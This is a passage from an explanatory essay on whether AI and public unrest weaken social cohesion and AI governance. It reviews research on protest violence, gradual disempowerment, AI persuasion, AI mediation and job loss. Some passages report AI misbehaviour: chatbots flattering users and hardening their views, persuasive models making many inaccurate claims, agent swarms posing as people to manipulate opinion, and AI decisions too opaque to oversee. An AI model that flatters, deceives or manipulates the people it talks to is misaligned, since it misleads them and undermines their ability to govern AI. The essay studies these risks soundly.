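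Canada had a similar but less dangerous case in September 2026, when vandals smashed windows and sprayed graffiti, including "burn the data centers," at the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute. They also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Montreal police said about ten people appeared to have taken part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions. The police described only damage to the outside of Mila's building, although Wilkins calls the labs "ransacked." Mila was an odd target for people afraid of AI, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known advocates of stricter safety rules.

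Most Americans reject political violence. In the Wisconsin survey, only 5 percent agreed that violence against political enemies was acceptable, down from 8 percent in the autumn of 2024, and the parties did not differ. Five percent of American adults is about 13 million people. Some respondents probably answered carelessly, and hardly any of those who agreed will ever attack anyone, but a handful of attackers can frighten many officials. The incidents so far are far less serious than the civil conflict that Yelnats T.J. feared in the 2022 essay on American destabilization.

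### Does unrest help or hurt AI governance?

Unrest could weaken AI governance by driving capable people out of public office. In a survey by the Brennan Center, a legal research group in New York, about four in ten local officeholders said abuse had made them less willing to run again or seek higher office. Violence could also discredit peaceful critics of AI. After the attack on Altman's home, some supporters of rapid AI development blamed people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, although PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, condemned the attack.

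The opposite view is that slow institutions act only when people are angry. Politicians had heard warnings about AI for years and done little. According to Wilkins, local opposition threatened about $130 billion of investment in American data centers by mid-August 2026, and investors and legislators had started to take notice.

Research on earlier protests suggests that peaceful and violent protests affect voters differently. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that after Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, white voters in counties near peaceful protests moved toward the Democrats, who were more supportive of civil rights, while those near violent protests moved toward the Republicans. Because protests don't happen at random, Wasow also compared places by how much rain they had in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain kept people indoors, and places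 with less of it had more violence and then fewer white votes for the Democrats. Wasow thinks the violence may have decided that year's presidential election.

Another study used rain to measure the effect of peaceful right-wing protest. On April 15, 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the country against taxes and government spending. Places with dry weather had bigger rallies and, the following year, more Republican votes. Their representatives in Congress then voted more conservatively.

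Violence does not always backfire. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which began when a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, voters in the area became more willing to fund public schools. In experiments, Brent Simpson and colleagues found that people became more supportive of a movement's moderates when another faction used extreme tactics, apparently because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. On that evidence, an attack might help a group like PauseAI if the public could easily tell the group apart from the attacker.

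All of this applies to AI only by analogy. The riots of 1968 and 1992 involved thousands of people with a grievance that outsiders could see, whereas the attacks over AI involved one person or a small group. Such attacks are more likely to seem like ordinary crimes than like a message from a community. Opponents of AI also don't face a hostile majority, since most Americans already agree with them that AI is developing too fast. Violence could therefore persuade few more people and could easily put off some who agree.

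So far, peaceful pressure appears to have worked better than violence in the United States. Voters restricted data centers at the ballot box, and residents delayed others by attending meetings, while no AI law is known to have resulted from an attack. The amount of harm the violence has done is less clear. Nobody appears to have counted the officials who resigned or changed their vote because of threats over AI, and those officials may not disclose their reasons.

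Threats complicate the idea that fragmentation matters less for tasks that need only a few people, because small groups are easy to intimidate. If two members of a nine-person council stay home because someone shot at a colleague's house, the outcome of a close vote may change, even if nearly everyone in the city opposes violence.

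## Whether AI itself divides people or helps them agree

Americans disagree about AI, and AI may also change how people argue. If it weakens their trust in one another or in their institutions, a vicious circle could follow. A less cohesive society would govern AI less well, and badly governed AI would do more damage, including to trust. Nobody has measured the whole circle, but experiments on its first step have found that chatbots are good at changing people's minds, which could divide people or bring them together.

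### How the circle would work

Suppose that AI does one unit of damage to cohesion, and that the resulting weaker governance leads to $g$ more units. Those lead to $g^2$ more, and so on. The total damage is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g} \quad \text{if } g < 1.$$

The circle could be real without being catastrophic, depending on $g$. If $g$ is 0.2, the circle adds only a quarter to the original damage. If $g$ is 0.9, the total is ten times the original damage, and if $g$ is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it.

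*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some event causes a permanent breakdown. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalized propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of distrust make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

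One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why people could never rebuild. She also doesn't say how much damage is too much, so it is hard to tell whether any real society is close to that point.

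*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human labor and cooperation. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on AI profits paid for a largely automated police force, a government would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Oil states are a partial precedent, since a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its people. Humans could lose influence in this way while the economy grew and crime fell, so the process might not look like a disaster.

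People in a harmonious society could also lose influence to AI, because competition pushes companies and states to replace them. But division would make it harder to organize against this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one system to weaken their influence in others, for example when companies that have replaced their workers use the profits to lobby against rules protecting human jobs. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

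In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give the most explicit account of this vicious circle. They argue that if AI erodes public consensus and the enforcement of rules, society will be less able to respond to the dangers of more advanced AI. They identify seven ways this could happen.

| Failure mode | What would happen |
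| --- | --- |
| Belief homogenization | People rely on similar chatbots, and public debate contains fewer different ideas |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots flatter their users and harden the views they already hold |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions overwhelm agencies that have to read them |
| Epistemic flood | Producing plausible content becomes far cheaper than checking it |
| Unauditable authority | AI makes too many decisions, too opaquely, for anyone to oversee |
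| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI also import its developers' values |
| Power concentration | AI replaces people's work and participation, and with them their leverage |

Only the first two and the flood of content directly concern cohesion. The others are mostly about state capacity or who holds power. One of the first two would make people's opinions more alike, while the other would make their differences harder to bridge.

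Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven are already visible to some degree. Their opening example is the robocalls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 people just before the state's presidential primary. But the case is also an example of a society correcting itself. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and it later fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million.

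The main criticism is based on corrections of this kind. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would slide toward catastrophe without resisting. Opposition would lower $g$, and there has been some already, such as the American votes to restrict data centers. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that AI would also be weakening the governments and culture through which people could resist. Resistance can also divide a society further, so it won't always make AI easier to govern.

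### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved opinions an average of 9.4 points toward the AI's position, compared with a control group.

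Giving the models personal information about each person made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average, though many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to individuals. Telling the models to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising persuasion from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Many of the models' claims were wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more convincing. They were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

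Persuasion didn't require a frontier model either. Special training raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from speed, since it wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of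 the partner's claims were false.

This evidence does not show that AI divides people. If a chatbot argues for the same policy with everyone, it may bring their opinions closer together. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. The effect on society depends on who uses persuasive AI, on whom, and for what.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about a different use of AI, in which someone runs a large group of agents that work together and imitate how people behave in groups. Most people judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so a thousand agents posing as people might influence someone whom a single chatbot could not. The article, which also appeared in *Science*, does not report an experiment, and it says the outcome isn't predetermined.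 David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote it, also worked on some of the most hopeful experiments in the field, so the warning and the hopeful findings don't come from opposing camps.

### How well AI helps people agree

Summerfield was one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants, usually in groups of five, each privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Members saw the likely winners, voted and wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised version.

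To test whether a person could mediate as well as the AI, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offered them a bonus for writing statements the group liked. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

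The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of people on the smaller side from the share on the larger side, so an 80–20 split scores 60. AI mediation raised the score by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred switching from one side to the other on an evenly split question. The score did not change this way when people only read each other's opinions. The team got similar results with a group chosen to represent the British population.

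It is less clear that this would work in real politics. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people may not trust a mediator whose reasoning they can't inspect. They also report that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the round of criticism, and people would disagree about whether that is fair. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI makes the mediator faster but doesn't save participants any time, because they still have to read, write and come back. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, though they had not seen what the AI could do.

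*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a philosophical objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. People can reach a statement they all accept by leaving out whatever they disagree about. For AI policy, that might produce a statement that AI should be safe and beneficial, which every lab would sign.

The other hopeful result is from 2024, when Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named by about 20 percent on average. The reduction lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that people who believe conspiracy theories were largely immune to evidence.

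*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) has since replicated the result in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the second, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. About 23 percent of those who initially leaned toward belief ended up leaning toward disbelief.

The first experiment showed that the AI's effect came mostly from the facts it presented. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a single tailored message was about four fifths as effective as a conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be just as persuasive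 as AI if they had the same evidence.

The experiments measured belief in one conspiracy theory, not trust in institutions. Correcting such beliefs might also raise trust, because conspiracy theories usually accuse governments, companies or scientists of something terrible. But other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### From one conversation to a whole society

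Nearly all these experiments measured whether people agreed with a statement, not whether they trusted or liked one another.

One field experiment did measure dislike. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used an AI model to identify hostile partisan posts in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. For ten days, they moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. Feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and cooled by about two points when they were moved up. In the American National Election Study, those ratings fell by 22 points between 1978 and 2024, so two points is roughly four years of change. This is good evidence that an AI system that arranges what people read can increase or reduce polarization, but nobody knows how long the change would have lasted.

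Persuasion fades considerably, as the follow-up surveys show.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 8 or 9 points | 36–42% after one month |
| AI on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders on the same issues | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
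| AI asking for donations to charity | 14.7 pence more per £1 bonus than professional canvassers | No detectable difference after about 4.5 months |

If a campaign persuades 10 percent of voters to have one of these conversations, and 1.9 points of the effect remain on election day, the average opinion among all voters moves by 0.19 points. If a rival campaign with equally good AI reaches as many people, the two effects roughly cancel out. Reaching even 10 percent would be hard, because few people would choose to have a long political discussion with a campaign's chatbot without being paid, as the participants in these experiments were.

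But the average can stay the same while people grow further apart. If everyone instead talked only to chatbots that supported their own side, and each side moved 1.9 points further from the center, the two shifts would cancel out in the average, but the gap between the sides would grow by 3.8 points. That probably overstates the effect of one conversation, since people who already hold a view have less room to move.

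The experiments could also underestimate the effect of AI. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and small influences that don't show up in a single conversation might add up over years. Researchers would struggle to detect this, because they can't easily find a comparable society without AI. They had the same problem with social media, and they still disagree about how much it contributed to polarization.

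AI may also harm trust without persuading anyone. If people know that anyone can cheaply fake a video or a crowd of supporters, they may doubt genuine ones. A politician caught on tape could then dismiss the genuine recording as fake. A better chatbot would help only if people trusted its assessment.

### Could job loss bring down the state?

AI could also divide people by taking their jobs. Timothy Heath, a defense researcher at RAND, argues in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that the greatest danger comes from unemployed professionals. He relies on the work of Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in past political crises. Turchin thinks that states tend to break down when ordinary people's living standards stagnate and far more people expect elite positions than can get them. Those who miss out have the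 money, education and contacts to lead other discontented people. According to Heath, about 75 percent of past societies in this situation suffered a civil war, revolution or other political collapse.

Earlier waves of automation mostly hurt factory workers, who had little power to fight back. But Heath expects AI to displace lawyers, programmers and financial analysts. He thinks democracies may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to suppress opponents by force.

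The 75 percent figure should not be taken as a forecast, because it depends on which societies researchers count and because it is easier to see that a country had too many would-be elites after it has fallen apart. Heath may also overstate existing graduate underemployment. He writes that more than half of American graduates are underemployed even ten years after college, but a 2024 study by the Burning Glass Institute and the Strada Education Foundation found that 52 percent were underemployed after one year and 45 percent after ten.

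Southern Europe is a counterexample. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment among young people in the labor force rose above 50 percent in Spain and Greece, and many of the unemployed had degrees. Protesters filled city squares and voters abandoned the old parties, but neither state broke down. People in both countries had family support, pensions and the option of moving elsewhere in Europe, but these might not help if AI were eliminating the same jobs everywhere.

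The evidence that AI is destroying professional jobs is mixed. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did much better. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that AI had almost no effect on their pay or hours. Both studies cover a period before AI agents could routinely do a day's programming, so the Danish result is only weak evidence that AI is having little effect in late 2026. The American pattern fits Turchin's theory fairly well, since in his account the people who cause unrest are often those who never got the position they had trained for.

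Heath fears that displaced professionals would be strong enough to topple the government, but in another scenario they would be powerless. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme case in which the owners of AI no longer need anyone else's labor and so have no reason to pay for schools or a basic income. Displaced professionals would have even less power if AI could predict and stop a revolt, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The two scenarios could happen in sequence. A revolt would be most likely to succeed after AI had taken many professional jobs but while soldiers and police officers were still human and could refuse orders.

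Unrest might come before the job losses. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. People who expect to lose their careers may strike or turn to radical parties while still employed. In 2023, at least, most Americans didn't feel personally threatened. Carvalho cites a Pew survey in which 62 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves.
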